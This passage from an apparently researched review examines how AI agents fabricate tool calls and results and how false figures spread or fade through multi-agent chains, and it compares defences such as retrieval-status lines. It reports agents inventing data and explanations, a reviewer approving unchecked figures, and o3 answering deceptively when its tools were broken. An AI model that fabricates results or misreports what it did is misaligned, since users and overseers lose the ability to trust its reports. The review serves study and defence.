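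This distinction fits the largest effects. The jump to 90.2% followed a change in training, whereas Kaynar and colleagues removed reasoning from existing agents. But it doesn't fully reconcile the findings, because Yin and colleagues also tested reasoning at run time. When they turned on thinking, hallucination without tools rose from 4.1% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% in Qwen3-32B. With 296 questions, these are increases of about 4 and 11 responses, which could be due to chance.

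With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 46.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-32B. The prompts may have contributed to these increases. Both prompts told the model to call functions "if needed", but the one for reasoning models also told it to think first and then make the call.

A better explanation may be that the studies asked models to do different things. Qwen3-235B's thinking version invented tool calls slightly more often in the tests by Yin and colleagues, but adopted fewer false results in those by Yang and colleagues. Reasoning can reveal that a false result conflicts with a calculation or a remembered fact. But when the user asks for a result that only a missing tool can supply, the model has nothing comparable to check, and reasoning about how to get the result may lead it to plan a call to a tool it doesn't have.

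The way models are rewarded in training probably matters too. Every task in Yin and colleagues' tool training could be solved with the tools provided, and every mathematics problem had an answer, so the model never earned a reward for recognising that it couldn't do what the user asked. This resembles the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise. When Yin and colleagues trained the reasoning model to prefer honest responses about missing tools, its hallucination rate when no tools were available fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its reward on ordinary tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

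OpenAI's results with impossible tasks suggest that training for reasoning doesn't have to increase fabrication. Both o3 and gpt-5-thinking are reasoning models, but gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI rewarded for admitting failure, was much less deceptive than o3 when their browsing tools were broken.

None of these studies fully separates the effects of training and run-time reasoning. The model that Yin and colleagues trained to reason presumably also reasoned during the tests, while the model they trained to call tools directly did neither. Yang and colleagues' comparison may also combine the two effects, because Qwen has released some thinking models as separately trained versions. A clearer experiment would train one copy of a model to reason and another to act directly until they performed equally well, then test both with reasoning on and off. The tests would need to include working tools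 as well as missing tools and false results, because a model that always refused would do well on the last two.

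## How a false value survives a chain of agents

Many systems divide a task among agents that work in sequence, and each agent often receives only the previous agent's text. If a wrong figure enters early, later agents may not have the evidence that would expose it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed wrong figures through a chain of four agents that wrote reports on companies' finances.

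### From a cost to an approved conclusion

In one example, the first agent output $71.2 billion for Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount a company spends directly on making its products. The true figure was $63.1 billion.

| Agent | What it could see | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Boeing's official filings | The cost was $71.2 billion |
| Analyst | The Researcher's text | The cost rose 8.3% in a year |
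| Writer | The Analyst's text | The cost rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion, reflecting supply chain disruptions |
| Reviewer | The Writer's text | The analysis is well structured and its reasoning is sound |

The Analyst's arithmetic may have been correct. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies that the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion. If that earlier figure was right, the true cost fell by about 4%, but the false figure of $71.2 billion made it appear to rise.

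The Writer then attributed the rise, which hadn't happened, to supply chains. Neither earlier step in the example mentions them, so the Writer appears to have fabricated the explanation, though it only relayed the figure.

The Reviewer could check only whether the report was internally consistent, and it was. Its approval added no evidence about the cost, though a reader might assume that someone had checked the number. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that answer questions by searching the web. An early step may leave it unclear which of a company's founders a question refers to. The agent that verifies the answer should then look more closely, but it receives only polished text that doesn't mention the uncertainty.

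### Detection at each stage

Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of expert-annotated questions about US companies' filings. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It changed amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points, so most of the errors were somewhat larger than the one in the Boeing example.

Two detectors then examined the output of each stage. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to sources, flagged claims that looked suspicious. A simple program compared the numbers with reference values, including the Researcher's unaltered output.

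| Output examined | GPT-4o judge | Reference checker | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most for both detectors when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. It fell less when the Writer turned the calculations into prose, and the Reviewer made little difference. In the final reports, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). At least one detector had found each of these errors at an earlier stage.

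Singh and Pawar conclude that the errors survived in a form that was harder to detect. However, the detection rates are shares of all 346 errors, including any that were no longer in the text. The Writer had only 300–500 words and presumably left some figures out. In a later experiment with a different model for the agents, only 60.7% of the altered figures remained in the final report when nothing checked them.

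If the first chain dropped figures at a similar rate, the judge's 50.9% would be about 84% of the figures that remained, higher than its 72.0% at the start. Some of the 82 missed errors may also have disappeared. The decline in detection therefore includes both errors that became harder to find and errors that were no longer there, and the study doesn't separate them.

Dropping the altered figure doesn't always remove the error, though. A report could omit the $71.2 billion but keep the false claim that costs rose 8.3%. A program that searches only for the altered figure would record the error as gone. Checking the growth rate would require the costs for two years instead of one.

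Singh and Pawar also don't report how often the judge flagged correct figures. A judge that flagged every figure would have detected every error, so it is unclear how well this one could tell wrong figures from correct ones.

### Stronger models as sceptics

The second experiment tested whether a better model could find the errors by judgement alone. Singh and Pawar gave four models the Researcher's altered output, in which the errors were still plain numbers.

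| Model | All errors detected | Altered dollar amounts | Altered percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

The models found most of the altered percentages, probably because adding or subtracting several points often produces an implausible value. A 15% change in a large company's costs is less likely to look odd.

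Singh and Pawar infer that scepticism has an inherent limit, because no model can recognise a plausible but wrong value without the source. This is true of a figure that stands alone, unless the model remembers the real one from its training. But other figures in the same text can expose an error. For example, revenue minus the cost of goods sold equals gross profit, so changing only one of the three makes them inconsistent.

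The 36-point gap between Llama and Qwen shows that the choice of model matters a great deal, and the experiment does not establish 87% as the limit. Singh and Pawar also project, but did not test, that Qwen would detect only 60–65% of the errors in the final report. This projection assumes that Qwen's detection rate would fall as GPT-4o's did.

### Checking after every agent

The third experiment compared three versions of the chain, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a single check after the Reviewer, and one had a check, or gate, at each of the three handoffs between agents. Every check used the same program to compare numbers with reference values. When a gate found an error, it passed a correction to the next agent.

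| Result | No checks | Final check only | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors counted as corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Consistency score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates helped. Of the errors that survived in only one of the two chains, 163 were in the chain without checks and 9 were in the chain with gates.

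The results are weaker evidence about when to check. Singh and Pawar write that their design isolates the placement of the checks, but the gates could correct errors, while the final check ran after the last agent had finished and could not change the report. The final check could therefore hardly have reduced survival. The difference of 2.3 points between the first two versions is probably due to chance.

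The comparison would be fairer if the final check could return the report to the Writer with a list of corrections. In the first experiment, the reference checker still found 67.1% of the errors at the last stage, so such a check might remove many of them. It would probably have trouble with false claims whose original figure had disappeared.

How much the gates lower quality is also uncertain. Singh and Pawar report a drop of 0.51 points from the final-check version to the gated one. Compared with the version that had no checks, the drop is 0.23. The two versions without gates wrote their reports in the same way, yet their scores differ by 0.28, so a difference of 0.23 could easily be noise.

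The gates caught 266 errors, but in 87 of them the next agent removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one, which left a gap in the report. The consistency score can't measure accuracy, because the model that assigned it didn't know the true figures.

The gates could compare each number with a value known to be right, which many deployed systems would be unable to do. A company could give its gates the original filings, but software would then have to find the right figure for the right year. If the task is to estimate something nobody has published, there may be no reference value. The gates also accepted any number within 2% of the reference, and Singh and Pawar did not test errors smaller than 5%.

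### Testing the Markov model

Singh and Pawar describe the chain as a Markov process with four states. An error begins as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally "invisible". In a first-order Markov process, the chance of each move depends only on the current state, regardless of what happened earlier. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the probabilities of escaping the three gates, the model gives:

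P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

They estimated each escape probability as one minus the share of all errors that the gate detected:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The model therefore predicts that 10.6% of errors survive, while Singh and Pawar measured 16.2%. They attribute the gap to numbers that agents had reformatted or rounded. But a product of escape rates should primarily predict the share of errors that escape every gate, and that share was 23.1%, more than twice the prediction.

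The prediction fails because the gates tended to miss the same errors. Gate one caught 261 errors and missed 85, and the other two gates together caught only 5 of those 85. Gate two caught 179 errors, but gate one had already caught at least 174 of them, which were still in the text. Gate two therefore caught at least 67% of the errors gate one had caught and at most 6% of those gate one had missed. Under the Markov assumption, these rates should have been about the same.

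The correct formula uses conditional probabilities:

P(escaping all gates) = P(escaping gate one) × P(escaping gates two and three, given escape from gate one)

The second factor is 80/85, or about 0.94, whereas multiplying the separate escape rates gives 0.43. All three gates ran the same program, so if the first gate misread a number because of its format, the others probably would too. Adding copies of a check therefore does little to catch the errors it can't detect.

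The escape rates also exaggerate how weak the later gates were, because they include errors that were no longer in the text. The following table gives rates based on the number of altered figures still in the text at each gate. The calculation assumes that the gates caught only figures that were still there.

| Gate | Errors still in the text | Errors caught | Share of all 346 | Share of those still in the text |
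|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 335 | 261 | 75.4% | 78% |
| Two | 243 | 179 | 51.7% | 74% |
| Three | 85 | 37 | 10.7% | 44% |

Gate three caught 44% of the errors still in the text, even though the earlier gates had probably removed the easiest ones to catch. Singh and Pawar cite its 89.3% escape rate as evidence that turning a figure into narrative is nearly irreversible, but about 84% of the errors counted as escapes were no longer in the text.

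The formula also doesn't account for agents dropping a figure on their own. Without gates, every escape probability is 1, so the formula predicts that all errors survive, but only 60.7% did. With gates, 80 errors got past all three, but only 56 altered figures reached the final reports, so the agents must have dropped at least 24 of those 80.

### What grew along the chain

In the version without checks, the share of altered figures found in the text fell at every stage, from 96.8% in the Researcher's output to 92.2%, 65.9% and finally 60.7%. (The first share is below 100% because the program couldn't match some figures written in different units.) The chain amplification factor is therefore about 0.63, so by this measure the chain reduced the errors.

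In the Boeing example, one wrong cost led to a false growth rate, an invented cause and an unearned approval. The error also became harder to trace, because someone who doubted the conclusion would have to work back through two other agents' texts to find the original figure. The example shows that this can happen, but Singh and Pawar didn't count how many claims depended on each error, so the study gives no average.

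In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) traced individual claims through chains of two or three agents that wrote about subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. They matched each claim to the most similar one in the next agent's output and compared how well the evidence supported the two. Overall, these chains reduced hallucination. Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims, left 21.3% equally unsupported and made 7.3% worse.

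Two features of that study limit the comparison with Singh and Pawar's. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier outputs, so it had more to check a claim against. The method also pairs each claim with only one later claim, so if a false cost produced both a growth rate and an explanation, it would track at most one of them.

### Planted falsehoods in other systems

A different approach is to count the agents that rely on a falsehood. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the first agent in a team. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if it stated the claim or reached a conclusion that depended on it. This definition would include an agent that used the growth rate without mentioning the cost.

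In five of the six agent frameworks they tested, every agent had adopted the claim by the end. Some of these teams included reviewers. For a chain, their model of the process reduces to:

aᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × aᵢ(t) + (1 − aᵢ(t)) × β × aᵢ₋₁(t)

Here aᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim from the previous agent, and δ is the rate at which agents abandon it. The best fit to the chain was β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, so agents usually accepted the claim and almost never gave it up.

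Singh and Pawar's agents dropped many more of the planted errors, possibly because the errors were of a different kind. A report can do without one of its many figures, but agents can't easily avoid deciding where to get their data. Instructions may also carry more authority than a number in another agent's text.

Xie and colleagues also varied when they corrected the error. An average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work preceded a correction at the second step, and 3.9 rounds preceded one at the sixth. This is a reason to correct errors early, but the measure counts the contaminated work done before the correction, so it would increase with almost any delay.

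In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured whether teams of agents could still complete their tasks after a model rewrote the agents' messages to include plausible falsehoods, for instance by replacing verified facts or removing words such as "likely". In MetaGPT, whose agents write software in a fixed sequence, GPT-5 still completed 45.3% of the tasks it had solved before, and DeepSeek-V3 completed 23.3%.

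Jia and colleagues attribute GPT-5's advantage to its ability to compare the messages with the original task, which MetaGPT keeps in a pool that all agents can read. Singh and Pawar's Reviewer had no comparable access. A later agent's access to the original material may therefore matter as much as its ability to reason about it. But the test scored whole tasks, so it doesn't show what happened to each false claim.

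A reviewing agent's instructions also affect whether it catches a false value. In Table-Critic, one agent judges another's answers to questions about tables. Jia and colleagues planted errors in this system and told the judge to trust the answers without verifying them. Only 6.3% of previously solved tasks still succeeded with GPT-5, compared with 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the instruction more closely, while DeepSeek-V3 often objected anyway.

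### Where errors begin

Singh and Pawar recommend putting the first check after the first agent, the Researcher. In their experiment, that check caught 261 of the 266 errors that any check caught, but they had planted every error just before it. In a real system, the Analyst could miscalculate or the Writer could invent a cause, and a check on the Researcher's output would catch neither error.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors that nobody had planted, in systems that research a question and write a report. The most common source was the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In two of the three systems, it was the most common source despite having one of the lowest error rates. An agent can contribute many of a report's errors because it writes much of the report.

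A substantial share of the errors began with other agents. In one case, a searcher fabricated a claim, and a researcher and the orchestrator both passed it on faithfully. In another, the orchestrator reworded a researcher's fabricated claim and kept its citations, so the claim appeared to have a source.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links later false claims to the earlier ones they rest on. In Google's and OpenAI's research agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others arose in the first third of the run. Early errors have more time to influence later steps, so this is weaker evidence for checking early than it seems. If errors were spread evenly and each one's chance of causing another were proportional to the time remaining, about 56% of the errors that led to others would still arise in the first third.

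Models have trouble finding where an error began, even with a complete record of the run. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 runs by seven agent systems, 443 of which ended in a plausible but wrong answer. People marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified that step 41.1% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% for runs of up to five steps to 23.9% for runs of eleven or more.

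These runs were unusually difficult because the researchers had removed the ones where four models agreed about the error. The people who marked the steps also disagreed at first in about 22% of cases.

GPT-5 was better at finding the step where an error started when it read each run one step at a time and stopped at the first error. Its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, though it used more than three times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Its score for judging whether a run contained a hallucination at all fell slightly, from 70.2 to 68.5.

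## Whether longer chains and larger teams increase errors

A longer chain has more chances to go wrong. If each of n steps fails independently with probability p, the chance of a run with no errors is:

P(clean run) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per step, about 37% of 100-step runs have no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The table gives the results for three error rates.

| Error rate per step | Clean after 10 steps | Clean after 100 steps | Steps until half of runs contain an error |
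|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | less than 0.01% | 7 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this arithmetic to argue that a small gain in accuracy per step can make a model capable of much longer tasks. They also state that the arithmetic assumes every step is equally reliable, whatever happened before, and no step corrects an earlier error.

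In this model, each step has a 1% chance of error regardless of earlier errors, so a 100-step run contains one error on average. Real chains can do better if later steps correct errors, or worse if one error makes others more likely.

### What correction changes

Suppose each step turns a correct text into a wrong one with probability p, and turns a wrong text back into a correct one with probability c. If e(t) is the probability that the text is wrong after step t, then:

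e(t+1) = (1 − c) × e(t) + p × (1 − e(t))

If each step makes a correct text wrong with probability p and corrects a wrong text with probability c, the share of wrong texts, e, approaches p / (p + c) as the chain grows. With p = 1% and c = 10%, that limit is about 9%. Without correction, 63% of texts would be wrong after 100 steps, so even weak correction greatly reduces errors in a long chain.

The chain amplification factor is the error level at the end of a chain divided by the level at the start. It depends on the starting level, even when the agents are equally reliable. If 2% of texts are wrong at the start, about 7% are wrong after ten steps, a factor of 3.4. With equally reliable agents and 30% wrong at the start, about 16% are wrong after ten steps, a factor of 0.5.

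A study's design can therefore determine whether errors appear to increase or decrease. The error count can't fall if researchers start with correct text, and it can't rise if they plant an error in every run and count only the planted errors. The second limit applies to the factor of 0.63 for the altered figures that Singh and Pawar followed through company reports.

### Errors that make further errors likelier

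Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes make it less reliable. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

The five largest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. The first turn is easier than later ones, though, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number.

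To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they added errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Larger models were no less susceptible.

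Self-conditioning can add errors only after a run's first error, so it doesn't change the share of runs that are error-free. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step until the first error and 5% afterwards. About 37% of 100-step runs are still error-free, but the average number of errors per run is about 2.5, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%. Self-conditioning therefore doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so early.

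Earlier mistakes may also matter less for current agents. Sinha and colleagues found that such mistakes did not affect models that reason before answering. These models could also execute far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing more than 2,100 and Claude Sonnet 4 completing 432. Both models were released in 2025.

The mistakes in this experiment were wrong sums, which the artificial history presented as the model's own. An agent that reads a fabricated claim from another agent, however, might trust it less than its own work, or more if the other agent seems to have checked a source.

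### Three agents revising one text

Jamshidi and colleagues also measured the amplification factor for their chains of writing agents. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three. They scored each response for hallucination from 0 to 1, based on how well reference facts supported its claims and on a language model's judgement.

| Measure | First agent | Last agent |
|---|---|---|
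| Hallucination score, two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 |
| Hallucination score, three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 |
| Factual accuracy, two agents | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Factual accuracy, three agents | 0.789 | 0.769 |

The amplification factor for hallucination was 0.837 for two agents and 0.645 for three, so hallucination fell along both chains. But factual accuracy also fell slightly. If error is defined as one minus factual accuracy, the chains slightly amplified it, with a factor of about 1.10 for three agents.

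The two measures can diverge because an agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less. In Jamshidi and colleagues' claim-by-claim comparison, agents deleted 11.4% of the claims and weakened another 19.4%. In a further 3.8% of cases, an agent distorted or needlessly removed a correct claim.

A larger problem is that each position in the chain seems to have had its own model. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score was 0.417564, the same as the average for the first agents. Llama 3 70B's average was 0.272413, the same as the average for the last agents in the three-agent chains. The remaining figures also fit if GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. The score might then have fallen along the chain because Llama's text gets low hallucination scores, whether or not it has earlier drafts to revise.

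A separate comparison in the paper helps test this by putting the three models in all six possible orders. The final score depended mainly on which model came last.

| Last model | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263–0.271 | 0.769–0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286–0.304 | 0.776–0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326–0.338 | 0.789–0.791 |

GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first and 0.332 when it wrote last. With the model held constant, the last-position score is therefore about 0.8 times the first-position score, while factual accuracy stays at about 0.79. The chain seems to reduce hallucination, but only a little more than half of the fall from 0.418 to Llama's 0.267 comes from having earlier drafts, and the rest comes from changing the model.

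Having one model revise its own answer had a smaller effect. Its score was 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single attempt, a factor of 0.89. Drafts by other models may therefore help more than a model's own.

These estimates are rough. The order comparison has no margins of error, and the paper gives two hallucination scores, 0.333 and 0.352, for the same retrieval baseline. The results also depend on the scoring method. When Jamshidi and colleagues removed components such as the step that divides a response into separate claims, the final score rose from 0.272 to between 0.301 and 0.338. Most of those components are part of the scoring method rather than the chain.

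The results also stop at three agents. The paper lists experiments on chains of five and seven agents and on chains with planted errors, but it reports no results for them. Its mathematical model predicts that each additional agent helps less than the one before until the score levels off. In the three-agent chains, however, the second step reduced the score slightly more than the first (0.079 compared with 0.071), which is easier to explain by the change of language model.

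### A definition that excludes shrinking errors

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, describes chains in which errors do grow. The paper presents CHARM, software that monitors an agent as it searches, reasons and writes an answer. Mishra defines a cascading hallucination by four conditions:

- One stage produces a factual error.
- The next stage receives the error as valid context.
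- The next stage's output is consistent with the error but factually wrong.
- The error is at least as large as it was before.

The last condition excludes any run in which a later stage shrinks the error, so a cascade's amplification factor is at least one by definition, regardless of how agents usually behave. Mishra accepts this, calling amplification across stages "definitional" when contrasting cascades with ordinary error propagation. Errors that stay the same size also meet the condition.

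The definition usefully names a type of failure that is hard to detect because each step looks reasonable given the one before. The experiments don't show how common this failure is, because Mishra planted the errors. They included false documents, misleading hints, and stage outputs stripped of words such as "possibly". CHARM flagged 89.4% of 1,500 runs with planted errors and 5.3% of clean runs. Mishra doesn't report how large the errors were at each stage, so the results don't show whether they grew.

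A small pilot used 50 runs without planted errors. CHARM flagged 38, and on inspection Mishra judged that 34 had the pattern of a cascade, with steps that were consistent with each other but wrong overall. The pilot shows that such failures occur naturally, but it cannot show how often later steps correct an early error, because all 50 runs came from a set that had ended in a wrong answer. If later steps corrected an early error in 80 of 100 runs, a researcher who examined only the 20 failures would find that the error had survived every time.

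Mishra notes that EVER, an earlier method that checks each claim as a model writes, targets the same build-up of errors under the name "snowballing".

### The figures 17.2 and 4.4

Agents in a team can also work side by side. The most quoted figures on errors in such teams come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure is easily misread to mean that a team of independent agents gives 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent.

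The current version of the paper defines two measures. The task-level factor is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor estimates how much extra computation is caused by coordination failures, based on the text that agents produce as they run. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors.

Some of the confusion comes from the paper itself, which still describes the factor of 17.2 as the result of individual mistakes that "cascade to the final output". A ratio of failed tasks could not be that high, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, and a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as many.

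The study covers 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. The table gives average results, with task-level factors calculated from the overall success rates.

| Layout | How the agents work | Tasks solved | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Separately, with no comparison of their answers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
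| Decentralised | In rounds of debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | Under a coordinator, with some direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Only the independent agents were clearly worse than a single agent, and their layout was unusually weak because the software joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. Decentralised teams had a much higher trace-level factor than centralised ones but solved slightly more tasks. The trace-level factor also did not significantly predict success in the researchers' statistical model, which accounted for other features of the team.

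The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives task-level factors for each benchmark, calculated from the reported success rates.

| Task | Solved by a single agent | Factor, independent | Factor, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
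| Office tasks | 62.9% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 1.92 | 1.66 |

Even the independent agents, whose factor was 17.2, failed about 31% less often than a single agent at financial analysis. An analyst's question divides into parts, so one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns, whereas a team used separate agents to look up the recipe and to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

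The higher failure rates in planning may not come from errors spreading between agents. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so teams that used some of it on messages had less left for the task. This is a fair way to compare computing use, but a team can fail because it had too little computing left, even if no agent misled another.

The study's best-supported result is that teams help less when a single agent is already good. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to help little or do harm. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) similarly reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

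### What favours growth or damping

Later agents can correct an error by checking it against the original source, if they have access to it. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents all saw the user's prompt, but it was only a question about a subject and gave them no source to check against. A single model that retrieved documents had higher factual accuracy (0.798 or 0.815, depending on the table) than the three-agent chain without documents (0.769), although its hallucination score was also higher.

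Models can partly rely on shared knowledge in place of a source. Any of the three models could correct a false claim about photosynthesis from memory, but the damping that Jamshidi and colleagues measured may not carry over to private or recent data, such as a bank balance. In their tests, average hallucination scores varied widely even among textbook subjects, from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes. They don't report the amplification factor for each subject, so their results don't show where revision helps most.

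Models that share knowledge can also share misconceptions. Agents that use the same model will probably miss many of the same errors, as Singh and Pawar's identical gates did. For those errors, c in the formula for correction is close to zero.

A checking role helps most when the checker is separate from the work it checks, because a checker without access to the earlier reasoning is less likely to be influenced by it. When a model reviewed its own final answer in Mishra's experiments, it detected only 12.8% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 14.5% of clean runs. Mishra also tested a separate checker that used a different model, was given only the question and the disputed claim, and consulted its own reference collection. It resolved 95.2% of the cases it handled. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the separate checker received only cases that two detectors had already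 flagged.

In Kim and colleagues' teams, a coordinator reduced omissions more than numerical errors. Agents failed to use information they already had in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. Numerical errors fell from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. In the hybrid layout, they rose to 26.4%, which the researchers attribute to rounding errors that spread between agents. A coordinator can easily notice when a report omits something the coordinator has read, but it has to repeat a calculation to find a rounding error.

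The layout also determines how much each agent has to read. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that many teams scale poorly because each new agent gives the others more to read. In their system, ScaleMAS, agents publish short messages to a shared store and cite the earlier messages or documents they relied on. A search returns only a few messages and favours those that other agents have cited.

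Larger teams don't have to do worse. With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, increasing the team from 1 agent to 16 raised success at web research from 38.1% to 65.3%. When all the members of a team read each other's work, success stayed between 28% and 32% as the team grew from 2 agents to 16, while the amount of text it processed rose almost ninefold. On a test of finding contradictions in software documentation, ScaleMAS kept improving up to 128 agents, the largest team tested, and reached 50.9%. The gains on a set of mathematical proofs mostly stopped at 16 agents.

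Some of the benefit came from running more agents rather than from sharing work. Four agents without a shared store solved 38.0% of the web research questions. Giving each agent a private store raised this to 46.8%, and letting them read each other's messages raised it to 55.1%. With eight agents, success fell from 60.0% to 40.8% when the search ignored citations. Other agents cited messages that named a document containing real evidence about twice as often as messages that named other documents, so citation was a useful sign of quality in these tests.

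Qi and colleagues measured how often teams succeeded, which is weak evidence about fabrication. Their contradiction test didn't penalise extra reports, so an agent could have invented contradictions without lowering its score. They also found that one failing agent did no noticeable harm to the rest of a team, but that agent returned only error messages and published nothing. An agent that publishes a plausible falsehood is a greater danger to this design, because each agent that relies on and cites the falsehood moves it higher in the search results.

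## Which defences reduce fabrication, and at what cost

A defence against bad input works only if something in the system detects the problem. Some defences rely on the model to detect that a tool's output is unusable. Others use software to compare the model's answer with the tool's output, or that output with what the tool should have returned.

To compare the defences, suppose a user asks for the total revenue from a table of 200 orders. The tool returns a success status but only the first 100 orders, which add up to $24,300. The true total is $51,000. The number of orders in the table appears in neither the question nor the tool's result.

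### Stating whether retrieval succeeded

Sethi and colleagues used a deployment prompt that told the model to defer to tool output. They added a short instruction requiring the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. The model had to write FAILED if the tool hadn't returned a usable value, and the instruction gave examples such as an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text.

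This reduced the rate of dishonest responses from 14.10% (97 of 688) to 0.87% (6 of 688). It improved 92 responses and made one worse.

Two other instructions helped less. The rate was 4.51% when the researchers replaced the instruction to defer with one to verify the result, and 6.54% when they kept the first instruction and added verification. Sethi and colleagues argue that all three versions make the model check the result, but only the status line gives it an alternative to answering. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because developers give them little reason to abstain. However, the status instruction also lists most of the failure types in the benchmark, which could explain part of its advantage. Testing the list without the status line would help separate the two effects.

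The same instruction also reduced the dishonest rate with other developers' prompts, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. With CrewAI's, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the business systems that the researchers hadn't used to choose the instruction.

Software can also read the status line. More than 99% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while 46–49% of responses without the line were fabrications, so a developer could block any response that omits it. A few responses correctly reported a failure but gave a false reason for it.

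The effect on valid results is unknown, because the benchmark contained none. A model that always wrote FAILED and gave no value would have scored perfectly. The researchers didn't test the status line on their three other models, which received only a verification instruction. That instruction reduced fabrication in all three, significantly in two.

In the orders example, the model has 100 readable rows and would probably write "OK". A user might then trust the wrong total more than they would without the status line.

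### Telling the model that it may abstain

Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report when data was unavailable and never to fabricate a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, while correct answers fell only from 45.6% to 44.9%. The instruction helped most when the tool reported a failure. When permission was denied, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. When the data was partial, fabrication rose slightly, from 38% to 40%. The instruction probably wouldn't help with the orders example either, since all 100 orders are real.

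Dip and colleagues used their record-counting tasks to test whether agents need evidence of a problem as well as permission to abstain. The table gives averages for seven open models.

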